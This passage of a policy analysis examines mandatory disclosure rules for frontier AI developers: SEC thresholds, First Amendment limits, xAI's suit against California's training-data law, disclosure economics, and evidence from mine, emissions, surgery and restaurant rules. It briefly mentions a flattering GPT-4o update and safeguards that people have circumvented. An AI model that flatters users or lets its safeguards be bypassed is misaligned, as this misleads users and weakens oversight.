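Strauss and colleagues propose counting the people behind SPVs. Hawthorn would then have 8,410 holders and have to register. The SEC might be able to make this change without Congress, because the law lets it define "held of record". Its rules already require looking through an arrangement if the company knows, or should know, that investors are using it mainly to get around the limit. That purpose is hard to prove, because SPVs have other uses, such as letting a lead investor manage hundreds of small stakes. Counting an organization as one holder is also a much older practice than the JOBS Act, so repealing the 2012 changes would not end it.

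Their other proposals are to narrow the exclusion for employees, which Congress wrote into the law, and to cap fundraising under Regulation D, a set of exemptions that lets a company raise unlimited money from accredited investors without registering. Under their cap, a company would have to start reporting once it had raised $1 billion in total or had 250 shareholders.

Counting the investors behind SPVs would miss some companies that the cap would cover, such as a developer that raised $50 billion from 30 institutions. But $1 billion is low for a rule aimed at frontier developers, and the cap would also cover many companies in other industries. Some companies could also avoid it by raising money outside Regulation D, for example from foreign investors, unless it counted all private fundraising.

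Moini prefers a trigger based on company size, which could be measured by valuation, revenue, capital raised or number of employees. Revenue seems the best of these because an auditor can check it, while a few investors can set a private company's valuation in one deal. OpenAI's 2025 revenue would have met a $10 billion threshold, but Anthropic's would not have.

A company can register under Section 12(g) without listing its shares on an exchange. OpenAI could file 10-Ks and 10-Qs and remain closed to ordinary investors. Readers would get audited accounts and material contracts, but not token volumes, unless the SEC also adopted one of the other routes.

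A disclosure requirement triggered by a company's revenue or valuation would probably need a new statute, because the existing test in the Exchange Act is based on assets and number of shareholders. Moini argues that no new statute is needed. Congress would also have to decide whether the trigger applies to all large companies, including private ones like Cargill and Koch Industries, or only to AI companies, which would require defining a frontier developer. Moini favors the AI-only trigger. A state could also require disclosure, as California has done for emissions from large private companies.

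### Where the SEC stands

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the agency, voted on 4 December 2025 to recommend guidance on AI disclosure. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the committee found current disclosures inconsistent. The draft, summarized in The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), would have each company:

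- adopt a definition of artificial intelligence
- disclose how its board oversees AI, if it does
- report how it is deploying AI and, where material, the effects on its internal operations and its customers.

These recommendations are mostly about companies that use AI. They would reveal little about a developer's token volume or computing capacity, and the disclosures would be hard to compare if every company chose its own definition of AI.

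Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, rejected the idea at the same meeting because existing rules already require companies to report material effects of AI (Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025)). He said investors "can rely on our current principles-based rules" (quoted in Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*). The committee's draft used those same rules, so he and the committee disagreed about whether companies need more detailed instructions to follow them.

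In 2026 the SEC has mostly proposed to reduce disclosure. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, Atkins (2026) presented optional half-yearly reporting as a way to encourage companies to go public and stay public. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that professional bodies for investment advisers, financial planners and analysts oppose the proposal. The Keep It Quarterly campaign counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them against, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). People who respond to a campaign aren't a representative sample, but the professional bodies' objections are harder to dismiss.

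A lawyer quoted in Governance Intelligence's *SEC proposes six-monthly reporting regime* says the proposal would change how often companies report, not what they report. But if Anthropic had been reporting half-yearly in 2026, its report to June would have included the profitable second quarter, and investors would have had to wait until early 2027 to learn about the third-quarter loss. Strauss and colleagues argue that if quarterly reports end, companies should have to provide fuller annual reports and more 8-Ks.

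Two other proposals would affect what investors can learn about an AI company. In September the SEC (2026) proposed rescinding the rule that makes companies put qualifying shareholder proposals to a vote. Shareholders have used that rule to request reports on AI. In November the SEC proposed, in *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), to concentrate pay disclosure on the chief executive and the chief financial officer. Current rules generally also cover the three other highest-paid executives. Investors might no longer find out if a head of product earned a bonus for increasing the time people spend with a chatbot.

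*A one-person quorum* (Behar, 2026) adds that the SEC plans to rewrite Regulation S-K itself, so guidance based on today's items might not last. Behar, a shareholder advocate who strongly opposes these changes, also points out that Congress designed the SEC for five commissioners, but since October it has had two, neither of them a Democrat. Under a rule amended in September, one can act alone if the other is disqualified from a matter. New AI disclosure rules look unlikely while Atkins leads the agency. Staff comments on individual filings are the most realistic federal route for now.

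### The free-speech limit

A disclosure law must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under this test, the government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and isn't unduly burdensome. Requirements that don't qualify face stricter tests, which they often fail.

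In 1978 the Supreme Court listed the exchange of information about securities among the kinds of communication that governments regulate without violating the First Amendment. But the SEC later lost a First Amendment challenge to part of its 2012 rule on conflict minerals. The rule made companies investigate whether certain metals in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some then had to state that their products had not been "found to be DRC conflict free". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court struck down the required statement in 2014, and again in 2015 after reconsidering the case. It held that *Zauderer* applied only to advertising and product labels, and that the phrase implied moral responsibility for a war. The duties to investigate and file a report survived because the manufacturers' free-speech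 challenge covered only the statement.

NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, has brought several later cases. Florida required social networks to explain each decision to remove a user's post, and an appeals court found this probably too burdensome for companies that remove millions of posts. The court was more accepting of general duties, such as publishing content rules. Another appeals court upheld a similar Texas law in full. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. It told them to ask whether the required explanations unduly burden expression.

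The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against the state twice in 2024. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to a law that required companies to report whether their services could expose children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it objected to a law that required social networks to report how they define and treat categories such as hate speech. In both cases, the judges thought the state was probably forcing companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

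### xAI's challenge in California

The same court now has xAI's case against AB 2013, California's training-data law. xAI argues that the law violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments (IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*). It claims under the Fifth Amendment that forced disclosure would take its trade secrets, a form of property, without compensation.

In March 2026 a district judge refused to block California's training-data transparency law while xAI's challenge to it continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he found that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* describes the trade-secret claim as too abstract to succeed at this stage. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the ruling did not hold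 the law constitutional. The judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

xAI appealed. In July the Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against government, filed a brief supporting California. It argued that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products (Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*). A ruling for xAI on free speech would make other states' disclosure laws riskier. A ruling on trade secrets alone would matter less for totals and averages, which reveal little that a competitor could copy.

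### Which metrics look safest

Revenue, debts and computing commitments in SEC filings look safest, because they are numbers from a company's own records and resemble what listed companies have disclosed for decades. Token volume, active users, ads per hour and metered electricity should also be fairly safe if the rule defines them precisely. Courts are more likely to object when a company has to judge its own conduct, so the wording of a requirement matters as much as its subject:

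| Subject | Safer requirement | Riskier requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Median and 95th percentile of minutes per day | The number of users who are addicted |
| Advertising | Average ads per hour | Whether the ads exploit users |
| Training data | Share of training tokens under license | Whether the company obtained its data fairly |
| Energy | Electricity used at each site | The company's responsibility for higher local bills |
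| Jobs | Hires and departures by occupation | Jobs that the company's AI destroyed |

For the monetization narrative, a law could probably require a company to state its revenue by source and whether it used return visits as a training reward. A law that made the company explain how its business model harms users would be on weaker legal ground, as would a compulsory version of Chakravorti's "Public Risk Statement."

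## Arguments for and against mandatory disclosure

A disclosure law can be legal and still be bad policy. The main economic argument against mandatory disclosure is that companies will publish useful figures anyway, because buyers think badly of companies that don't.

### Why silence looks bad

Suppose many firms are selling shares, and the firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it to buyers at a cost of 10. Buyers pay what they think a firm is worth, and they value every silent firm at the average quality of all the silent firms.

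If no firm disclosed, buyers would value each at 50. A firm with a quality of 80 could do better by disclosing, since it would get 80 and pay 10. So could every firm above 60. Once those firms disclose, the average of the silent ones falls, and more firms have a reason to speak up:

| Silent firms | Their average | Which of them gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 50 | Those above 60 |
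| 0 to 60 | 30 | Those above 40 |
| 0 to 40 | 20 | Those above 30 |
| 0 to 30 | 15 | Those above 25 |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | None |

The process stops at firms worth 20, which get 10 whether they disclose or not. Four-fifths of firms therefore disclose without a law, and buyers already know that the rest are worth little. A mandate would make the remaining firms spend 10 each, which is their average worth, and would tell buyers little they hadn't guessed.

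### What breaks the argument

Buyers need to be able to compare what firms publish. Suppose each firm chooses its own definition, which adds between 0 and 60 points to its figure. Buyers who can't see the definitions might subtract the average, 30, from every figure. They would then value a firm of quality 50 that honestly reports 50 at only 20, leaving it with 10 after costs. The firm would do just as well by publishing nothing, and better by exaggerating. AI developers are close to this position, since SpaceX's three counts of its AI users differed by a factor of 11.

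Buyers also have to know that a silent firm has the information. Suppose half the firms have never measured their quality, and buyers can't tell which half. Silence is then less suspicious, because a silent firm may not know its own quality. With the same disclosure cost of 10, a firm that knows its quality stays silent if that quality is below about 52, compared with 20 before. Buyers value silent firms at about 42, which is what a firm of quality 52 would have left after paying to disclose.

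When a technology company publishes nothing about how its product affects users, outsiders can't tell whether it is withholding findings or has none. Facebook studied how its algorithms affected users and withheld the findings, according to the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025). OpenAI admitted after its flattering GPT-4o update that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy".

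Finally, buyers penalize companies for withholding information only when they care about the subject, and they seldom care about higher electricity bills in a town near a data center. Large investors may not need public disclosure, since they can ask companies for the figures privately. OpenAI, for example, reached a valuation of $852 billion without publishing its accounts.

A mandate can also prevent a lot of duplicated work. When Anthropic left its total computing commitments blank in October, several newsrooms and analysts calculated the total and got different answers. If 500 readers each spend four hours on a figure that the company's accountants could produce in 20 hours, a rule that makes the company publish it saves 1,980 hours. The company has little reason to count this saving, because almost all of it goes to other people.

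### What AI companies choose to publish

Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. GPT-5 nano, a small language model, classified the tone of the 7,440 with enough text, labeling 66.6% positive, 18.4% negative and 15.1% neutral. The filings were mostly about deals and finances, and rarely about safety. Companies reported most effects of AI under Item 8.01, an optional heading for news that no other item requires.

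The tone of a filing can't show whether a company hid anything. A filing about a big new contract sounds positive because the contract is good news, and if two-thirds of what happened to these companies was good, a complete and honest record would sound just as positive. Strauss and colleagues also don't compare these filings with 8-Ks on other subjects, which may be equally positive. A better test would start from bad events that outsiders can see, such as long outages, and count how many led to a filing.

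The AI Disclosures Project also reviewed 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading AI companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It used GPT-4o-mini to sort the papers by subject. Only 4% of the companies' safety and reliability research dealt with problems that appear once people are using a product, such as misinformation, financial harm or copyright liability. The rest concerned work done before release, such as benchmarking and studying how models work internally.

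This is a very small share, though papers are only one way to publish. A company may study its products after release and put the results on its blog, or keep them private. The review also ended before OpenAI's large study of how people use ChatGPT came out later in 2025. Both projects suggest that companies publish selectively, but neither can show how much they leave out.

### Securities rules

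There is less evidence on whether mandates work than supporters or opponents tend to admit. *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* (Leuz and Wysocki, 2015) reviews the research and finds few studies that could show whether a mandate caused the changes that followed it. A new rule often covers every company at once, so researchers have no unaffected companies for comparison. The review finds even less evidence on whether mandates benefit society as a whole. The most useful studies compare companies covered by a rule with similar companies that were not.

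In 1964 Congress extended SEC reporting to larger companies whose shares traded "over the counter", meaning outside the stock exchanges. Greenstone and colleagues, whose work Leuz and Wysocki review, compared these companies with similar ones on the New York and American exchanges that already had to report. The newly covered companies' shares did much better between the law's proposal and the date it took effect, but no better afterwards, as one would expect if investors had already priced in a benefit. The companies' operating results also improved.

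Battalio and colleagues tested the same law in another way. If SEC reporting had made over-the-counter companies more valuable, moving to the New York Stock Exchange should have raised their share prices less after 1964 than before, because they would already have had part of the benefit. The researchers found no significant difference. Most of these companies had been sending shareholders certified annual accounts before the law, so it may have changed less than it seemed to. Leuz and Wysocki consider the question open, and add that even a real rise in share prices could have come at the expense of the insiders who controlled the companies.

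A 1999 rule shows the drawbacks of mandatory disclosure more clearly. It required every company on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic system that quoted the shares of small companies, to report to the SEC. Bushee and Leuz (2005) found in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* that the rule pushed many smaller companies off the board. About three-quarters of the companies that hadn't been reporting to the SEC, more than 2,600, ended up on the Pink Sheets, a market with fewer rules, where their shares were worth less and harder to trade. Knowledge at Wharton reports that only 1,920 of the board's 5,613 companies were still on it two and a half years later.

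Shares in the companies that stayed and began reporting became easier to trade. Shares in companies that had been reporting all along also became easier to trade, and their prices rose, even though the rule required nothing new of them. Bushee and Leuz suggest that these companies benefited because everyone on the board now had to report. These results depend on whether the small Nasdaq companies used for comparison were really similar, but they fit a common argument for mandates, that honest companies gain when others have to be honest too.

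### Mines and greenhouse gases

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, which also produced the conflict minerals rule. The section required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports, and to file an 8-K within four business days if inspectors found an imminent danger. The government already posted all of this information online, usually within a day of the inspection.

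Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines belonging to the 151 companies under the rule with mines whose owners didn't report to the SEC. At the companies' mines, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, but labor productivity also fell by about 0.9%. Public anger after the disaster might have affected the two groups differently, but the groups had followed similar trends for the previous decade and had reacted alike to a 2006 safety law that covered every mine.

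Investors seem to have been part of the reason. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change* reports that mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a company disclosed an imminent-danger order in an 8-K as when the order appeared only on the government website.

Since 2013 the UK has required listed companies incorporated there to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) uses verified emissions data that the EU already collected from individual plants for its carbon market, totalled for each owner. Companies under the UK rule cut their emissions by about 8% relative to listed companies elsewhere in Europe, with no significant change in their gross margins.

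More than two-thirds of these companies had already been reporting to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary scheme with no binding standards. The mandate therefore seems to have achieved something voluntary reporting hadn't. However, UK power producers also faced extra charges on emissions in those years, which makes the effect of the rule harder to isolate.

Witney (2026), in *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy*, reviewed several studies of the UK rule. He finds the emissions reductions significant and lasting but probably not repeatable, because companies seem to have taken the easy options first. He also warns that the studies don't prove that the rule caused the reductions. No one knows why companies acted. They may have feared investors, noticed ways to save money, or wanted to look no worse than their competitors. The rule didn't cover emissions by suppliers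 and customers, which make up most of the total for most companies, and the studies don't show any reduction in them.

### Hospitals and restaurants

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) studied their effects using national data on Medicare patients at risk for heart surgery. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but hospitals also performed fewer bypasses on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that didn't count toward the score. Overall, the report cards led to more treatment and worse health, especially for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues conclude that they did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

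Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying and 20 with a 10% risk. If the surgeon operates on all of them, 2.8% will die on average. Turning away the 20 sickest cuts the rate to 1%, although the surgeon is no better at surgery. A state can adjust its figures for how ill the patients are, but surgeons may know things about a patient that the adjustment misses.

Restaurant hygiene grades were long a favorite example of disclosure that works. In 1998, Los Angeles County made restaurants display their grades in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospitalizations for food poisoning fell by 20%.

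Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with more data, and the 20% fall did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness would probably have fallen anyway. They found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. A few outbreaks also cause most of the hospitalizations, so a study of a few years can easily find an effect by chance. Ho and colleagues add that even their improved methods couldn't reliably detect a large effect.

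In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result when the comparison was with central and northern California, but accepted that the fall in illness was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, responded by questioning whether one county's grades could have cut illness by 20% across the whole region at once. Their criticism convincingly shows that nobody has established that the grades kept people out of the hospital, though it doesn't prove that the grades failed.

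The higher inspection scores are not much better evidence, because scores can also rise when inspectors grade more generously. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

### What carries over to AI

The mining and emissions rules both seem to have changed companies' behavior by bringing together facts that were already public but scattered. Analysts have had to piece together Anthropic's computing contracts from its suppliers' filings, so a single table of those contracts in Anthropic's own report could similarly affect its behavior, even if specialists learned nothing new from it.

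Those rules also covered figures that managers can control and for which it is obvious whether higher or lower is better. Electricity and water use are similar. A rise in token volume, however, is neither good nor bad for the public, so there is no particular reason to expect that publishing it would improve anyone's conduct. Publishing it would mainly help investors and lenders value the company. The studies of the 1964 law are more relevant to token volume, but their findings conflict.

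The emissions studies illustrate a risk of limiting disclosure to a company's own operations. The UK rule left out suppliers' emissions, so a company could reduce its reported total by paying a supplier to do its most polluting work. Similarly, an AI developer that had to report only the electricity used at its own data centers could report less by renting capacity instead. Anthropic, for example, rents most of its capacity.

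Researchers would have trouble measuring whether an AI rule worked. The mining study covered 151 companies, and a rule for frontier developers might cover fewer than ten. An effect of 8% would also be almost impossible to detect at a company like Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Regulators could more easily ask whether lenders, grid planners and others had used the figures in a decision.

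### Trade secrets

If Anthropic found a way to serve tokens at half the cost and had to publish its average cost, every competitor would learn that the saving was possible and start looking for it. Anthropic would then gain less from its discovery and have less reason to fund the next one. A disclosure requirement is especially unfair when it applies to only some companies. Today, for example, OpenAI can read Anthropic's filings without Anthropic being able to read OpenAI's.

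Supporters can answer that competitors would learn from an average that a saving exists but not how to achieve it, and would learn much the same from a cut in Anthropic's prices. When every developer has to publish, each also gets to see its competitors' figures. The unfairness to Anthropic is therefore as good a reason to extend the rules to OpenAI as to relax them for Anthropic. This answer doesn't work for competitors beyond the law's reach, such as a Chinese developer that sells nothing in the United States. A confidential report is better for figures that would reveal a method.

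### Boilerplate

Critics of mandatory disclosure expect new rules to add more risk warnings to company filings. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Lawyers have good reason to add warnings, because investors may sue over a risk the company left out but are unlikely to sue over a warning about something that never happened.

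Some of Anthropic's warnings, such as the statement that its shares involve "a high degree of risk", could appear in any prospectus. Others are unusually direct. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic also states that its most capable models have shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. Both statements describe things that have already happened, but they would be more useful to investors with numbers, such as how often people got around the safeguards.

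A company can answer a question about its "approach to AI risk" with a page of boilerplate, but a question about how many tokens it processed calls for a number. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis finding that 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their latest annual reports in 2024, and they found that SEC staff had repeatedly written to companies asking for more detail. A mandate should therefore require mostly figures, with text only to explain them.

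### Gaming

The bypass report cards show that a published score can do harm when people find an easier way to improve it than doing better work. AI developers would have similar opportunities. A company that had to publish its agents' success rate could raise it by giving them easier tasks. One that had to publish its energy use per query could count each step of a long task as a separate query, which would lower the figure without saving any electricity.

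Totals are harder to game than ratios because the company can't improve a total by changing the denominator. If a ratio is necessary, the company should publish both numbers behind it. In the hospital example, readers who saw the number of operations fall from 100 to 80 would have reason to ask what happened to the other 20 patients. An auditor can also check whether the company changed how it counts.

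Companies that report voluntarily already choose measures that flatter them. A mandate can make this worse by focusing attention on a few numbers, so regulators should be slow to publish rankings or grades.

### Standards fixed too early

A law written in early 2023 might well have required developers to report how many questions people asked their chatbots each day. By 2026 an AI agent could work for hours on a single request, so the count would be a poor measure of how much people used AI. Companies would still have to publish it until lawmakers changed the rule, and might design their products to suit the metric.

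The UK emissions rule suggests that a mandate doesn't have to fix every detail. According to Downar and colleagues, it required "robust and accepted methods" without prescribing a particular one, and companies still cut their emissions. However, accepted methods already existed for emissions, including official weights for adding different gases together, while nothing similar exists for tokens.

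If a standards board writes the definitions, each one could expire after three years unless the board renews it. Waiting for the technology to settle will leave developers with more to lose from common definitions, because each developer is meanwhile building its billing systems and investor presentations around its own.

### The burden on small firms

Perault's *AI Model Facts* argues that disclosure mandates favor large companies because startups have few lawyers, face penalties for mistakes, and might have to follow different rules in 50 states. The essay comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and so has an interest in lighter rules. But the same compliance cost does burden a small company more. A reporting system that costs $3 million a year would take 6% of revenue from a company with $50 million in sales and 0.006% from one with $50 billion.

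The OTC Bulletin Board rule provides evidence for this objection. Regulation FD, which stopped listed companies from briefing favored analysts, provides some too. Leuz and Wysocki report that it reduced unfair advantages among investors but seems to have reduced the information available about some smaller companies and technology firms, partly because fewer analysts covered them.

Perault proposes a short fact sheet for each new base model, covering details such as its release date, the languages it supports, its benchmark scores and the date when its training data ends. Startups that adapt someone else's model would be exempt. The sheet would cost little to produce and would be useful to customers, but a lender or a grid planner would learn nothing about the developer's business from the items he suggests.

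A size threshold, such as $1 billion a year in spending on computing, would better address the objection because it would exempt almost every startup. A growing company might keep its spending just below the limit for a while, but it could hardly do so for long and remain at the frontier, since Anthropic spent about ten times the annual limit in a single quarter.

### Going private or moving abroad

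A mandate that covers only listed companies makes staying private more attractive. If OpenAI expected to publish token volumes and unit costs after an IPO, it might delay going public, and the public would get neither those figures nor its financial statements. More than 2,600 companies left the OTC Bulletin Board to avoid filing ordinary SEC reports. Leuz and Wysocki also cite studies in which riskier companies switched from public bond offerings to private loans after the securities laws of the 1930s.

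Frontier developers have more to lose by leaving than those small companies did. Anthropic and SpaceX raised a combined total of about $156 billion in their share offerings, and few private investors could replace that much money. Leaving the Bulletin Board for the Pink Sheets also lowered companies' share prices. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars for data centers seems unlikely to base its decision to list on the cost of publishing a few more figures.

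Lawmakers could also remove the incentive by applying the rules to large private companies. This would be harder to justify because, as Witney points out, protecting the market is a weaker reason for disclosure when a company has no outside investors who regularly trade its shares. Another reason, which Moini offers, is that much of the economy now depends on these companies. An OpenAI outage in June 2025 lasted about 12 hours and broke customer service tools that other businesses had built on its models. If the public's dependence is the reason for the rule, companies should have to disclose figures that matter to the public, such as outages and spare capacity, as well as the accounts that an investor would want.

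Moving abroad to avoid disclosure is harder than staying private. A developer could incorporate elsewhere and list in New York as a foreign company, which would free it from filing 8-Ks. But moving would not exempt it from a rule that applies to everyone who sells in a market, as the EU's AI Act does.

### Four kinds of disclosure

How the objections apply depends heavily on the kind of disclosure. A "comply or explain" rule requires a company to publish a figure or say publicly why it hasn't, while a confidential mandate requires it to report to a regulator but not to the public.

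| Objection | Voluntary | Comply or explain | Confidential mandate | Public mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | No forced loss | Small, since the company can decline | Small, if the regulator protects the data | Largest, but modest for totals |
| Boilerplate | Common | Likely in the explanations | Less likely, since the regulator can ask again | Common in text, rare in figures |
| Gaming | Companies pick flattering figures | Companies can decline to publish bad ones | Less temptation, less outside scrutiny | Most temptation, most scrutiny |
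| Standards fixed too early | No standard to fix | Low risk, since companies can explain a poor fit | Moderate | Highest |
| Burden on small firms | None | Low | Moderate | Highest without a size threshold |
| Going private or abroad | No reason to | Little reason to | Some, if it covers only listed companies | Most, if it covers only listed companies |

This table leaves out the benefits, which makes voluntary disclosure look best. Of the four options, only a public mandate gives every reader the figure from every company, including those with bad news.

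Companies may also change their behavior only if their disclosures are public. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) compares research on public and unpublished report cards, and concludes that providers improved their care, and selected patients to improve their scores, only when the results were public. If this holds for AI, mandatory confidential disclosure would avoid some gaming but wouldn't do much to improve behavior unless the regulator acted on what it learned.

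Confidential access to company records could still help outsiders understand how AI affects people. The AI Disclosures Project proposes giving researchers limited samples of companies' records on high-risk uses of AI, letting approved auditors search the records more fully, and giving regulators the most detail. Companies that took part in good faith would get some protection from lawsuits. Tiered access suits records of conversations, which nobody should publish, better than it suits revenue or token volume.

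Comply or explain has had less testing. The UK's financial regulator has proposed it for listed companies' reports on emissions from their suppliers and customers, according to OneStop ESG, but a proposal isn't evidence of whether it works. In theory it deals with one of the problems in the silence argument, because a company has to say whether it has the information. In the earlier example, half the firms had never measured their quality, and the other half could stay silent and be mistaken for them. If every silent firm had to say truthfully which group it was in, firms that knew their quality would again stay silent only if it was below 20, instead of below 52.

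However, the rule could also discourage firms from measuring anything. If a firm honestly said it had never measured its quality, buyers would value it at the average, 50. If it did measure, and disclosed the result only when that was profitable, its expected value would fall to 42, because it would probably have to pay for disclosure. A developer has to count tokens to bill customers, so it can't claim not to have measured them. But it could make that claim about signs that users are becoming dependent on a chatbot, so for figures like that a rule should require the company to measure as well as to explain.

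For a new metric with a clear purpose, a comply-or-explain rule could be a reasonable first step for a year or two. If most developers publish the figure and find the definition workable, a public mandate would add little cost and cover those that refused. If they all give good reasons why the definition doesn't fit their business, the standards board can change it before anyone has to rely on it.
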